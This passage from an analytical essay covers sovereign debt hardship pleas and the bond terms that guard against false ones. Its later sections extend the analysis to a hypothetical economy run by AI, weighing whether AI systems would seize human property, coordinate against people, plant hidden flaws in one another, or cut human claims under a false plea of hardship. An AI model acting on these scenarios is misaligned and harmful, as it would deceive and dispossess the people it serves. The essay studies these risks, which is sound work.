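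The information that both sides need still arrives slowly. Eight countries restructured debts to private creditors between 2020 and mid-2025, though some had not finished by then, and recent cases took longer than earlier ones, according to the IMF's stocktaking. Governments often settled with official lenders before private creditors, which contributed to the delay. The IMF says it can help by sharing information with private creditors and by using its "good offices" to keep the parties talking.

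### Homeowners, pensioners and dividends

Citizens with a claim on their own government usually have to rely on domestic courts. Three American cases show how much depends on the legal status of the claim. One involved a private debt, but the ruling set out conditions under which a state may relieve debtors in an emergency.

The US Constitution forbids states to pass laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts." In 1933, during the Great Depression, Minnesota passed a law that let courts give homeowners more time to buy back a foreclosed property. John and Rosella Blaisdell had lost their Minneapolis house to a lender, the Home Building and Loan Association, and had until May 2, 1933, to buy it back. A court extended the deadline by two years, on condition that they pay $40 a month.

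In *Home Building and Loan Association v. Blaisdell* (1934), the US Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes reasoned that the emergency was real, the law protected society in general instead of a favored few, and its terms were reasonable. He noted that the debt remained in full, interest continued to accrue, the lender received a fair rent while it waited, and no extension could run beyond May 1, 1935. Justice George Sutherland dissented, arguing that the framers had written the contracts clause because states were passing debtor relief laws in hard times, so hard times were a poor reason for an exception to it.

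Later in 1934 the Court unanimously struck down an Arkansas law that protected life insurance payments from creditors, because the relief had no time limit and did not depend on need. In *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977), it added that judges should defer less to a state that is cutting its own obligations, since the state has a financial interest in finding the cut justified.

In 2013, with its pension funds more than $100 billion short, Illinois tried to cut its obligations with a law that reduced annual pension increases, capped the salary that counted toward a pension and raised the retirement age for younger workers. The state defended the law as an emergency use of its power to protect the public. But the Illinois constitution of 1970 makes membership in a public pension system "an enforceable contractual relationship" whose benefits "shall not be diminished or impaired."

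The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law in May 2015. The clause contains no exception for emergencies, and the court refused to add one. It also thought the plea would have failed the ordinary test for when a state may impair contracts, because the legislature had underfunded the pensions for decades and had recently let a temporary income tax increase lapse. The legislature could also have raised taxes or spread the cost of the shortfall over more years.

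The ruling protected the benefits but did not add money to the pension funds. Illinois courts had held in earlier cases that the clause gives members a right to their pensions when due, but not a right to make the state set aside a given amount each year. Pensioners with a strong legal claim still depend on the state's future revenue.

Alaskans had a much weaker claim. The state invests part of its oil revenue in the Alaska Permanent Fund and pays residents a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. Under the formula set by statute, the 2016 dividend would have been a little over $2,000 per person. After oil prices collapsed and left a deficit of several billion dollars, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and residents received $1,022.

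The fund held more than $50 billion at the time, so the state could have paid in full. Walker argued that the cut would help preserve the dividend for the future. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued. In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto without deciding whether the hardship justified it. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but sends its income to the general budget unless a law provides otherwise. It also generally forbids the legislature to reserve revenue for a particular purpose in advance. The court concluded that the dividend needs an annual appropriation, which the governor can veto like any other.

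The Illinois and Alaska cases had opposite outcomes mainly because of where the promise was written. The Illinois constitution protected pensioners' contract against any reduction, so the state had to defend its excuse for cutting pensions. Alaskans had a formula in ordinary law that could not bind later budgets, so the state did not need an excuse to pay them less.

### What makes the answer predictable

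A written test helps only if it settles the points people will dispute. Illinois pensioners could read the constitution and form a good idea of their rights. Foreign investors in Argentina also had a written test, but the word "necessary" left open how bad a crisis had to be, which alternatives counted and who had to prove what, and arbitrators decided these questions differently. But a fixed rule has a drawback, since the Illinois clause would apply in the same way even in a disaster the state had done nothing to cause.

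Judges of a hardship plea need to be independent of the debtor, but independent judges can still disagree. The tribunals that heard Argentina's plea were all independent of the country, yet they reached opposite results, and without a proper appeal nobody could impose one reading on all of them. Judges also need to be free of other interests in the outcome, such as the IMF's interest as a lender. Even the Illinois judges had a stake. Although the 2013 law spared their own pension system, the clause they applied also protects that system.

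Self-inflicted harm is the hardest point to judge consistently, because nearly every debt crisis has both foreign and domestic causes. If a finding of self-inflicted harm rules out all relief, a small difference in how a judge weighs the causes can decide the whole claim. In the earlier example of a government that neglected precautions, lenders did better by reducing relief than by refusing it. A judge with the power to do the same could reduce relief for bad policy without having to declare the government either blameless or responsible. The debtor should probably bear the burden of proof, because it holds the records of its own decisions.

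The tribunals agreed more about time limits. The CMS tribunal rejected Argentina's plea but said any excuse would have ended with the crisis anyway. The LG&E tribunal gave exact dates, and the Continental tribunal refused to extend the excuse to late 2004. But investors learned those limits only years afterward. The Minnesota law set its final date in advance, so the Blaisdells' lender knew how long it might have to wait. Alaska's veto contained no promise to restore the formula, and the legislature has regularly set the dividend below the formula amount since.

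## Which contract terms guard against a false or exaggerated plea?

A tribunal that judges a plea of hardship years later does little to stop a government from exaggerating it at the time. In recent restructurings, creditors have tried to address this by writing terms into the new bonds that make an exaggerated plea expensive or a false one easy to expose. Most of these terms also burden governments that told the truth.

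### When the forecast is too gloomy

When a government bases its plea on a gloomy forecast, its creditors can't yet show that the forecast is wrong. But they can grant the relief and take some of it back if the economy does better than expected. Suppose a government owes 100 and says it can pay only 60, while its creditors think it can pay 75. They agree on a bond that pays 60, plus 15 more if output beats the forecast. A government that sincerely believes it has a 10% chance of beating the forecast expects to pay 61.5. One that privately believes the chance is 80% expects to pay 72, so it loses most of what it hoped to gain by exaggerating.

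Sri Lanka issued macro-linked bonds in its December 2024 exchange. According to the IMF, the bonds' terms depend on a single test, on November 15, 2028, of average GDP in dollars for 2025–27 and cumulative real growth. Broadly, if GDP averages more than $88.6 billion and real growth exceeds 11.5%, the principal and the interest rate both rise; if both measures fall short, the principal falls but the interest rate stays the same. The IMF gives the lower GDP threshold as $86.7 billion in one place and $88.6 billion in another. The size of each change depends on the threshold reached and the bond's maturity.

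Real growth is a control variable, a second measure that keeps dollar GDP from changing payments by accident. GDP in dollars depends on the exchange rate as well as on production. Output of 30 trillion rupees is worth about $86 billion at 350 rupees to the dollar and about $94 billion at 320. If the rupee were temporarily strong during the test years, Sri Lanka could pass the dollar threshold without being any better able to pay. Under the two-part test, it would owe more only if real growth were also high.

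The second condition makes hardship harder to fake, because Sri Lanka gets a cut in principal only if both measures are low. But it also gives the government a way to hide success, since either measure can block the increase in payments. A government that reported real growth of 11.4% instead of 11.6% would avoid the extra payments for the rest of the bond's life. The bonds allow the use of the IMF's published data, which offers some protection, though those data are largely based on the country's own national accounts.

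Payments on Suriname's oil-linked security, issued alongside its new bonds, depend on oil royalties rather than national accounts. Suriname keeps the first $100 million in royalties from Block 58, an offshore oil project, and holders then receive 30% of the government's annual royalties from it. If the project never produces oil, Suriname owes nothing on the security. The amount owed to holders grows at 9% a year, or 13% in some circumstances, but total payments can't exceed 2.5 times the original amount (about $787 million).

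Royalties are easier to check than GDP, since the companies that pay them also keep records. They are also money the government actually has. But the government could evade payment in other ways, such as by delaying the project or agreeing to take more of its income as ordinary taxes and less as royalties.

The Bretton Woods Committee recommends that triggers measure cash the government can use to service its debt, and that payments be able to fall as well as rise. It also favors caps on payments, partly to preserve the debtor's incentive to behave well. Suriname's security measures cash and has a cap, but it can't reduce what the country owes on its other bonds. Payments on Sri Lanka's bonds can rise or fall, but they depend on GDP, which is only a rough guide to the cash in the treasury.

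### Is it worth paying for a faster deal?

Investors told the IMF that these instruments speed up negotiations, because the two sides don't have to wait for later forecasts to settle their argument. Ghana's experience is consistent with this. Its creditors discussed a similar instrument, but they considered the IMF's forecasts generally fair and accepted ordinary bonds.

The IMF's main worry is that a temporary boom can permanently increase a country's debt payments. For example, Zambia's B notes initially pay 0.5% interest, with principal repayments starting in 2051. If the trigger is met, the interest rate eventually rises to 7.5% and the notes must be repaid by 2035. A country that sincerely expected a weak recovery could have a few good years, trigger the higher payments and then fall back into trouble.

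The investment bank Lazard, which advises governments on restructurings, is more critical in *Sovereign Debt – Towards More Complex and Costly Capital Structures?* (2026). It attributes the spread of these terms to creditors' distrust of IMF forecasts, and notes that debtor countries used to keep all the gains from a strong recovery. Future lenders may now charge more because they can't tell how much the country will owe. Lazard suggests that contracts should let governments buy these instruments back, and that governments should do so as early as they can. Zambia has begun to retire its own early.

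A buyback could reward exaggeration if the government bought while its gloomy forecast was still holding down the price. Creditors can limit this by setting the price in advance, although a price high enough to deter abuse makes the buyback less useful to an honest government.

### Hardship the debtor cannot invent

A contract can guard against a false plea by tying relief to an event the government can't invent, such as a hurricane. Grenada's 2015 bonds and the bonds Barbados issued in its 2018–19 restructuring let the government postpone payments after a severe natural disaster. The triggers depend on the Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility, a regional insurer that estimates losses with a computer model. For a hurricane, the model uses data on the storm's path and strength, so the government doesn't have to submit a damage estimate that its creditors might distrust. Grenada used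 its clause after Hurricane Beryl in 2024.

Basing relief on modeled losses also reduces moral hazard. If relief depended on the actual repair bill, a government that neglected its sea walls would receive more. When a model estimates losses mainly from the storm and the property in its path, neglect brings little or no extra relief.

The clauses postpone payments rather than cancel them, so a government has little to gain from abusing them. If it postpones a payment of 50 for a year at 7% interest, it then owes 53.5. Creditors who could have earned 12% elsewhere lose the equivalent of about 2.2 today. After a disaster, having the 50 immediately may be worth much more to the government than the 2.2 its creditors lose.

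A model can still be wrong about a particular storm, and an honest government gets no relief if the estimated loss falls just short of the threshold. The clauses also leave out most hardships that governments plead, such as a banking crisis or a collapse in exports. Lazard adds that they usually cover only part of a country's debt, so they rarely make much difference to its overall ability to pay. In April 2026, a group of bondholders in the London Coalition initiative proposed broader clauses that would let governments pause payments.

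Outside measurement helps less when the debtor can influence what is measured. One of the two triggers in Zambia's B notes is an indicator that the IMF and the World Bank use to judge how much debt a country can carry. Zambia doesn't calculate the indicator, but it includes a World Bank rating of the country's policies and institutions, so better government can raise Zambia's debt payments. At one IMF review the indicator stood at 2.62, just below the 2.69 that would trigger higher payments. Sri Lanka's governance-linked bond instead rewards better government. Its interest rate falls by 0.75 percentage points from late 2028 if the country meets governance targets, which would save about $80 million by 2035.

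### A second default after relief

Creditors who have accepted a loss also worry that the government will soon ask them to accept another. A loss reinstatement clause restores some or all of their original claim if the government defaults again within a set period. For example, if bondholders had cut a claim of 100 to 63, a clause restoring the full claim would mean that talks after a second default in that period start from 100 instead of 63.

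The clause also protects bondholders' share of any later settlement. Suppose other governments are owed another 100 and agree to wait longer for it but not to reduce it. After the first restructuring, the bondholders hold 63 of a total of 163, or 39%. If the clause restores their claim to 100, they hold half. The IMF points out that the total creditors recover still depends on what the country can pay. A larger claim can therefore only shift money from one creditor to another.

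Ecuador's 2000 restructuring was the first to include such a clause, which took effect only if the country left an interest payment unpaid for more than 12 months during the bond's first ten years. Recent versions take effect sooner. If triggered, they would add 28% to the principal of the new bonds in Sri Lanka and Zambia, and 51% in Ghana. Ghana's clause lasts until the end of 2032, while Zambia's was due to end with the last payment from its IMF program.

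No clause had taken effect by the IMF's 2025 review, even though Ecuador and Belize had both defaulted again. Ecuador bought back bonds in 2009, and Belize's creditors agreed to new terms before a 30-day grace period ran out. A grace period gives a government time to negotiate, whether it is honest or opportunistic. Courts might also refuse to enforce a clause they consider a penalty out of proportion to the creditors' loss.

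### Ukraine exchanges its GDP warrants

Ukraine agreed to a much harsher clause in December 2025, when it replaced its GDP warrants with ordinary bonds. It had issued the warrants in a 2015 restructuring to compensate creditors for a 20% cut in principal. According to the Ministry of Finance of Ukraine's *Ukraine Announces Exchange Offer and Consent Solicitation for Existing GDP-Linked Securities*, if GDP was above $125.4 billion, holders received 15% of the value of real growth between 3% and 4%, and 40% of the value of any growth above 4%. Payments after 2025 were uncapped.

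The warrants' formula counted a partial rebound from an invasion as a boom. Ukraine's output fell by nearly 30% in 2022 and grew by 5.2% in 2023. Output was still about a quarter below its prewar level, but the warrants produced a claim of $643 million, which Ukraine didn't pay. Reconstruction after the war could have produced much larger claims. The government's modeling put payments between 2025 and 2041 at $6 billion to $20 billion, according to the Ministry of Finance of Ukraine's *Ukraine Completes the Restructuring of GDP-Linked Warrants*.

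Holders of 99% of the warrants accepted the exchange. They gave up a notional $2.64 billion of warrants for $3.50 billion of new C notes, about $34 million of other bonds, and cash, which Interfax (2025) put at up to 7%. The C notes pay interest that rises in steps from 4% to 7.25%, and Ukraine must repay the principal between 2030 and 2032. If it pays on schedule, interest and principal will total about $4.4 billion. This is below the low end of the government's estimate for the warrants, but Ukraine must pay it even if growth is poor.

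The holders' committee agreed only after Ukraine added loss reinstatement, as reported in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine reaches agreement on restructuring GDP warrants with their holders* (2025). The formula is in the Ministry of Finance of Ukraine's *Terms and Conditions of the Step Up C Notes Due 2032* (2025). In simplified form,

claim per $1,000 of C notes = $1,000 × (notional amount of warrants + interest since 2015 − payments received) ÷ notional amount of warrants

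Interest accrues at 7.75% a year from November 12, 2015, and compounds daily. Each payment holders have received reduces the balance from the day Ukraine paid it.

Suppose Ukraine missed the payment due on February 1, 2027. The $2.64 billion would have grown to about $6.3 billion, and subtracting past payments would leave about $5.7 billion. Dividing that by $2.64 billion gives a claim of roughly $2,170 for each $1,000 of C notes. Ukraine would owe about $7.6 billion in total, about a third more than $5.7 billion, because the claim per note is calculated from $2.64 billion but applied to the notes' face value of $3.50 billion.

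The clause takes effect automatically if Ukraine misses any payment on the C notes or declares that it can't pay them. It also takes effect if Ukraine reaches a debt deal with other governments and then seeks to restructure the notes in connection with that deal. A default on Ukraine's other international bonds can trigger it too, unless Ukraine publicly states that it will leave the C notes out of the restructuring and does so. This gives Ukraine a reason to spare C noteholders when it imposes losses on its other bondholders.

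The clause also affects voting power. Ukraine's bond terms let it pool several series into a single vote, in which holders of 75% of the combined principal can bind everyone. The C notes make up about 19% of the combined principal when pooled with the earlier A and B notes, too little to block a deal alone. But including them in a pooled vote triggers the loss reinstatement clause. If the older notes' own loss reinstatement has also been triggered, the C notes' claim rises to at least 31.43% of the pool, with an exception for some triggers after March 2027. Holders of about four-fifths of the C notes could then block the deal.

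Investors had asked for even more in an earlier proposal, which would have kept the C notes out of pooled votes with the older bonds altogether, according to Octus' *Ukraine's Official Creditors Expected to Oppose Warrantholders' C Bond Demands*.

### Punished for being invaded?

*Reset with Side Effects* (2026), published by the German debt-relief campaign Erlassjahr, argues that the clause artificially inflates the debt and gives the former warrant holders an effective veto. Ukraine will probably need more relief because of the war, and the clause makes that relief harder to get. Other governments have promised to restructure their own claims on Ukraine by spring 2027, and the IMF's downside scenario includes a deeper restructuring. If Ukraine then has to restructure the C notes too, the clause will apply just as it would to a government that borrowed recklessly and refused to pay.

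The theory of hidden hardship supports this objection. Punishing every plea can make sense when lenders can't tell true pleas from false ones, but everyone can see that Russia invaded Ukraine. A penalty for defaulting because of the invasion can't deter the invasion, so most of the harm it does serves no purpose.

Creditors still have reason to want some protection. They can verify the war but not how much relief it justifies, and a government could keep citing it long after a recovery. The warrant holders also gave up securities that might have paid far more than the new bonds. A narrower clause could have protected them by restoring the original claim without the extra third, and by exempting a default that an independent body attributed to the war.

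The clause has also caused trouble among creditors. UNN's *Ukrainian bondholders seek improved terms after GDP warrant exchange* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that some holders of the bonds issued in Ukraine's 2024 restructuring considered asking for similar protection. If every creditor's claim grew by the same proportion, their shares wouldn't change, so none would be better protected against the others. Ukraine would have a larger debt on paper and a harder negotiation.

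### Pleading hardship to some creditors only

A government can tell its bondholders that it has no more money and then offer another lender a better deal. A most favored creditor clause requires it to give the bondholders the same benefit. The clause compares what each side recovers:

recovery rate = present value of payments received ÷ amount of the claim

The protection depends heavily on the date used to calculate present value. Zambia's clause values later settlements as of the date of the original bond exchange, at a discount rate of 12%. Suppose the bondholders recovered 50%, and another creditor waits five years and then receives payments worth 80 on a claim of 100. Discounted back five years, the 80 counts as about 45, which is less than the bondholders' 50, so the settlement passes the test. The discount accounts for the creditor's longer wait, but it also lets the government give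 better terms to those who hold out.

Sri Lanka's clause values a later settlement on the day it happens, so delay doesn't lower the measured recovery. But because it exempts payments under final court judgments, it rewards creditors who sue and win. Ghana's clause has no such exemption, so Ghana could face a conflict between obeying a court and keeping its promise to bondholders. The IMF also warns that these clauses can make it costly to settle with lenders a country depends on, such as those that finance its trade.

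### Duties to disclose

Creditors can't judge a plea of hardship if they don't know what else the government owes. Lazard cites a study of 52 loans backed by natural resources, signed between 2004 and 2018 and worth more than $164 billion. Only about half of the loans examined appeared in the World Bank's debt records. Some governments had recorded such loans as advance payments from a customer instead of debt. A lender with a secret claim on oil revenue may be repaid first while the government tells its other creditors that it can't pay.

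Companies that borrow usually have to give lenders regular financial information, but governments rarely accept this duty in their bonds. Recent restructurings have begun to change this. Sri Lanka must publish details of its public debt twice a year, including the lenders, amounts, currencies and interest rates. It must also list its settlements with other creditors and hold a call with investors within 45 days of each report.

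Most breaches of these duties don't count as a default. The main exception is that Sri Lanka defaults if the IMF hasn't published enough data to run the test for the macro-linked bonds and Sri Lanka fails to publish its central bank's annual review of the economy. Ghana's duties are stricter, since a breach can be a default. Its loss reinstatement clause can also take effect if Ghana refuses to let the IMF publish staff reports. The IMF cautions that such broad triggers could increase the debt of a country that can still pay, and even cause a restructuring.

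Ukraine's 2024 B notes address the problem in Argentina's warrants. Some of the notes pay more if GDP in 2028 is high enough, and Ukraine must ensure that the IMF's database includes the figures needed for the test. If statisticians rebase or restate GDP, Ukraine must also supply the data from before the change. Argentina's creditors had to go to court for such data. But the old figures could still be wrong, and it may be hard to keep up an old series for long.

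A duty to disclose is most useful if an outsider can compare the report with other records. Lazard would make IMF programs and development bank loans conditional on full disclosure, including collateral and the debts of state-owned companies. The IMF says lenders should stop using confidentiality clauses that prevent governments from disclosing what they owe. For a government with few trained staff, the easiest workable duty is probably to report a short list of figures it already produces, with time to correct mistakes before any penalty applies.

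| Term | Abuse it addresses | Remaining loophole | Cost to an honest debtor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher payments after a strong recovery (Sri Lanka) | Gloomy forecasts during debt talks | Understating either measure avoids the increase | A brief boom can raise payments for years |
| Share of oil royalties (Suriname) | Understated future revenue | Delaying the project or taking the income in another form | Loses part of a windfall it didn't foresee |
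| Disaster trigger measured by outsiders (Grenada, Barbados) | Invented or self-inflicted hardship | A government that could pay may still postpone payment after a qualifying storm | No relief for other shocks or for losses the model misses |
| Loss reinstatement (Ukraine) | A second default soon after relief | Sparing the protected bonds and imposing losses on others | A much larger debt, even if the default was unavoidable |
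| Most favored creditor clause (Zambia) | Pleading hardship to some creditors and paying others more | Settling later, when the same payment counts for less | Harder to settle with lenders it depends on |
| Duty to disclose (Sri Lanka) | Concealed debts and side deals | Recording a debt as something else, with little penalty | Staff time and the risk of an accidental breach |

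## Would an economy run by AI have reason to honor human claims?

The contract terms that creditors have won from Sri Lanka, Ukraine and others work only if the debtor has something to lose. The same is true of reputation in the debt models, where a debtor repays only if it would lose more by defaulting than it would save.

Suppose AI systems make most economic decisions and hold most of the bargaining power. In this "AI order," people live on human claims, entitlements to part of the economy's output such as shares, pensions or a public dividend. The AI systems do the work and pay for new investment from their own earnings, so they don't need people's labor or savings. The government in the loan example valued its lenders' trust because it profited from their loans. An AI order with no use for people's money would gain nothing from their trust, so the same motive alone would not lead it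 to pay them anything, however patient it was.

Something else would have to deter default. The two main proposals are trade between people and AIs, and AI owners' interest in keeping their own property safe.

### Trade between people and AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib and Goldstein start from present law, under which companies own AI systems and may shut them down or retrain them. If an AI has its own goals, humans and the AI each gain by attacking first under that law, although both would be better off at peace. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, so that humans and AIs can trade.

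In their illustrative numbers, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. A side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is therefore better whatever the other side does. Trade changes this because it earns each side 3 a round for as long as both survive, which adds up to more than 5,000 after 1,667 rounds. This calculation leaves out discounting. With it, the test looks much like the one for a government:

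5,000 ≤ 3 ÷ (1 − δ)

The discount factor must be at least 0.9994 per round, and below that no number of rounds is enough. This requires extraordinary patience if a round lasts a year, but only an annual discount factor of about 0.80 if a round lasts a day.

People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might still have labor to sell even after AIs surpass them at every task. For example, an AI whose goal is to find prime numbers, and which never has enough computer chips, loses search time whenever it uses chips to steer a repair robot, so it may hire people to maintain its servers instead. But if it is short of energy rather than chips, people compete with it for what it needs most, and it does better to take the energy and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails once human labor has no value to AIs. Selling land or other resources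 only postpones that failure.

Trade also protects workers better than it protects people who live on their claims, because a pensioner has no future work to withhold. An AI order could stop paying human pensioners and still hire human workers, unless the workers refused to accept this.

### Other owners as enforcers

Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, also wants AIs to own property, but doesn't assume people have anything to sell. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI labs. The essay argues that if AIs took people's property, every other owner would have reason to fear being next.

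Assadi gives the example of Alaska in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. Non-federal property in Alaska is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and would win any war that followed. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because owners everywhere would lose confidence in their property, and would work and invest less. The damage can be severe. Assadi says industrial output in Soviet Russia fell by 80% as the Bolsheviks nationalized industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921.

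The Russian case supports only part of the argument. The Bolsheviks took property from people who were running farms and factories, and did so during a civil war, so output would have fallen even if no one else had felt threatened. Taking property from people who produce nothing would not directly reduce output, so the whole deterrent would have to come from the reaction of AI owners.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised the possibility that the AIs could protect every owner that does useful work and cut out the rest. Assadi replied that today's useful AIs will become obsolete in turn, and will then be living on their savings as people are. Even the best AIs, which might never become obsolete, would have to worry about a "general strike" by the weaker ones they employ.

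In debt theory, the nearest parallel is Cole and Kehoe's idea that a default changes how workers and other outsiders judge a government. Bulow and Rogoff's reply to it also applies here, since a claim of this kind is safe only up to the damage that breaking it would cause. An AI owner would oppose a seizure of human property if

its share of the seized property ≤ added risk of losing its own property × value of its own property

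Suppose an AI's property is worth 100 and its share of property seized from humans would be worth 5. If the seizure raised the AI's chance of later losing everything by 6 percentage points, it would expect to lose 6 to gain 5 and would oppose the seizure. If the added risk were 4 points, it would support the seizure. Nobody knows the real figure, which would depend on how many kinds of AI there were and how soon each expected to be replaced.

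| | Lenders and a government | People trading with AIs | AI owners' mutual security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reacts to a default | Lenders | Human workers and sellers | Other AI owners |
| What the defaulter loses | Future loans and insurance | Gains from trade | Safe property and willing workers |
| When the threat is weak | It can save and insure elsewhere | People have nothing to sell | AI owners think only people are at risk |

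A cheated lender has lost its own money, but AI owners lose nothing directly when an AI order defaults on human claims, and may even profit. They will therefore react only if the default changes what they expect for themselves.

### When AI owners would feel safe

Assadi names three alternatives to the present system of property that would remove this protection. One is a single dominant AI, which would have no other owners to alarm. It could emerge if AI systems improved their own software in an accelerating loop. Progress would accelerate if software efficiency doubled more than once for each doubling of total research effort, and would die out if it doubled less than once. Assadi thinks it is about as likely as not that efficiency has doubled more than once in recent years, but that the number of doublings would be lower if AIs had to improve without new chips or outside data. Assadi puts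 the chance of such an explosion at 5–10%, and calls the underlying estimates very noisy. If it happened, property rights would offer people little protection.

AIs might also coordinate well enough to seize human property while reliably promising to leave one another's alone. Assadi doubts this, because even fully rational parties hide information from one another and struggle to bind their future selves. Two AIs could jointly build a third to enforce their agreement, but one of them might plant a hidden flaw in it. Assadi adds that a large gap in sophistication needn't lead to theft, since Amazon doesn't rob a man who sells ice cream on the beach. However, Amazon doesn't control the police and courts that protect him, and an AI order might. AIs could also seize human property without perfect coordination, as long as they agreed on where the seizures would stop and trusted one another to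 stop there.

A rule that protects only AIs would draw an obvious line between AIs and humans. Assadi answers that most natural divisions between groups never lead to war, and that denying AIs rights would make this one more dangerous. But the argument that AIs should honor human claims because they too will become obsolete is weak against such a rule, since the rule would still protect outdated AIs. The argument works only if AIs suspect that owners who broke their commitments to people would later break their commitments to AIs.

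The historical evidence is mixed on whether owners draw that lesson. In the 1830s the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees and took their land. Assadi argues that this was costly because other tribes then had good reason not to trust the government. But those tribes were also outside the settlers' system of property. The settlers are a closer match for AI owners, and Assadi gives no evidence that they came to fear for their own farms. In the interview, Filan pointed out that people kill pigs without worrying that AIs may one day follow their example. Assadi replied that pigs don't observe any rule against killing, and that most people have never considered that possibility, whereas AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming.

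Seizure could also start with one AI's mistake and then spread. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of trying it, even though it was a bad idea for all of them. With 200 independent AIs, there is a 63% chance that at least one would try. Assadi agreed that the others would then have less reason to hold back, but thought AIs might police one another to prevent it. Assadi puts the overall risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These estimates exclude smaller losses, such as a cut in what people receive.

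### Ownership without influence

Human claims could also lose most of their importance without anyone breaking a promise. The blogger Beren compares people in an AI economy to Europe's landed aristocrats, who entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics. The aristocrats lost their dominance within one or two centuries, in many countries peacefully.

According to Beren, the new wealth came from factories and railways instead of farmland, and most of it went to new firms that existing owners couldn't easily buy into. Even today no fund lets an investor own a share of every startup. Landowners also didn't know how much a site was worth to a manufacturer, so they couldn't charge the full amount. Small losses of this kind compound:

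remaining share of the economy = (share of value kept each round) ^ number of rounds

If people lost 1% of their share of the economy to AIs each round, their share would halve after 69 rounds. Beren thinks established owners in practice keep less than half each round. If they kept exactly half, people who began with everything would have about 3% after five rounds. They could still be better off, as Beren expects. If the economy grew a hundredfold in that time, their 3% would be worth three times what they started with.

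Human claims become cheaper to honor as their share shrinks. If an AI owner stood to gain only 1 from seizing human property instead of 5, an added risk of just over one percentage point would deter it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a related point about taxes. Americans with six-figure incomes give up roughly 20% of their pay to support old people they have mostly never met, because paying is easier than emigrating or breaking the law, but they might not accept a rate of 99%.

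But owners with little influence are badly placed to question a claim of hardship. Beren notes that managers already know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and expects the gap to widen when AIs run firms that people can barely understand. Human shareholders might not be able to tell whether a reported bad year was real.

The law itself may also become less reliable. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions have served people partly because they needed people. Governments rely on citizens to pay taxes, staff the army and police, and apply the law. If AIs did all this, governments would have much less reason to listen to voters, even if elections continued. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue and answer less to their citizens. A public dividend wouldn't fix this, because people would then rely for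 income on a government that no longer needed them. AIs might also outbid people for land and energy, so even a claim paid in full might not cover necessities.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts like this one assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while AIs still needed human workers, people would keep some of their leverage.

Assadi disagrees with Kulveit's group about what would keep the law in force. Assadi thinks it would be the AI owners' own need for secure property. But courts could protect AI owners' property and still read a pension law narrowly. Some people in online debates about AI property rights also worry that a neutral rule could ruin people. For example, a tax on land set at what a data center could earn there would apply to every owner, but a family in an ordinary house couldn't pay it.

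### When the seizure looks like hardship

Assadi's argument concerns total expropriation, and in the AXRP interview Assadi accepts that taking part of a group's property can be rational. Before the removals, Thomas Jefferson had wanted the tribes to adopt modern farming and give up most of their land in what Assadi calls a "semi-coerced sale". Assadi thinks that plan made economic sense, but does not call it just. Assadi also says that if people fought AIs or denied them all rights, people might end up with only part of what they were owed.

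The interview discusses debt only briefly. When Filan remarked that people deep in debt sometimes do dubious things, Assadi answered that a debtor who can't pay would obviously default, and that defaulting is very different from starting a war. Assadi didn't consider a debtor who can pay but says it can't.

None of these writers applies the theory of excusable default to this case, so what follows is an inference. If AIs openly seized human property, every other owner would see that property was no longer safe. If they instead cut human claims and blamed hard times, other owners would be alarmed only if they disbelieved the excuse or thought someone might use it against them.

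In the earlier example, the AI with property worth 100 would gain 5 from a full seizure, but the seizure would cost it 6. Cutting human claims by a fifth would gain it only 1, but if other owners accepted the cut as a normal response to a bad year, the risk to its own property might rise by only half a percentage point, which costs 0.5. It would therefore support the cut. If the excuse continued to work, three more cuts, each a fifth of the remaining claims, would also be worthwhile, and would leave human claims at 41% of their original value.

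People get the least protection from other owners' fears when the excuse for cutting human claims is vague. Suppose the rule is that human claims fall by a fifth if electricity supply drops by 10%. If the AI order made the cut after a drop of 2%, every AI owner could see that it had broken a rule and would have to wonder which rule it might break next. If the rule instead allowed cuts "in times of serious hardship", owners would see no clear breach, and the cut would cause less alarm.

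It is also weak when only people hold the kind of claim at risk. Alaska's dividend cut in 2016, for example, gave residents little reason to fear for their houses or shares, because that property didn't depend on a yearly appropriation. An AI order could similarly cut a humans-only dividend without making any AI's property look less safe.

AI owners could probably detect a false plea of inability to pay more easily than people could, but that wouldn't necessarily protect human claims. Lenders who catch a government lying stop lending because their own money is at stake, but AI owners who share in the savings from a false plea have a reason to keep quiet.

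### Real emergencies

Human claims can still allow some excuses, because a war, a long power failure or the loss of their chip supply could prevent AIs from keeping promises they fully intended to keep.

Suppose that in such an emergency each unit of resources is worth four times as much as usual to the AI in the example. Withholding the full 5 it owes people is then worth 20, more than the 6 it would lose in security, so the AI repudiates the claim. If the agreement lowered the claim to 1 in an emergency, withholding it would be worth 4, less than the 6 lost, and the AI would pay. The risk-averse government in the loan example was likewise more willing to honor a loan that forgave repayment in bad years.

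A reduction that follows a clear rule could even reassure other owners, because they would see the AI order keep its word under pressure. If it repudiated a rigid claim it couldn't afford, they might doubt its other promises too. This matters only if the AI order needs other owners' confidence. A single AI in control of everything could declare an emergency whenever it liked, or stop paying without giving a reason.

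## How could human claims be written to survive a plea of hardship?

If an AI order could cut human claims by announcing a bad year, it would have little need to seize anything. The terms of a claim partly determine how well people can resist such an announcement. Existing proposals for sharing the proceeds of AI specify in detail how much to collect, but they rarely cover excuses for paying less.

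### What the existing proposals cover

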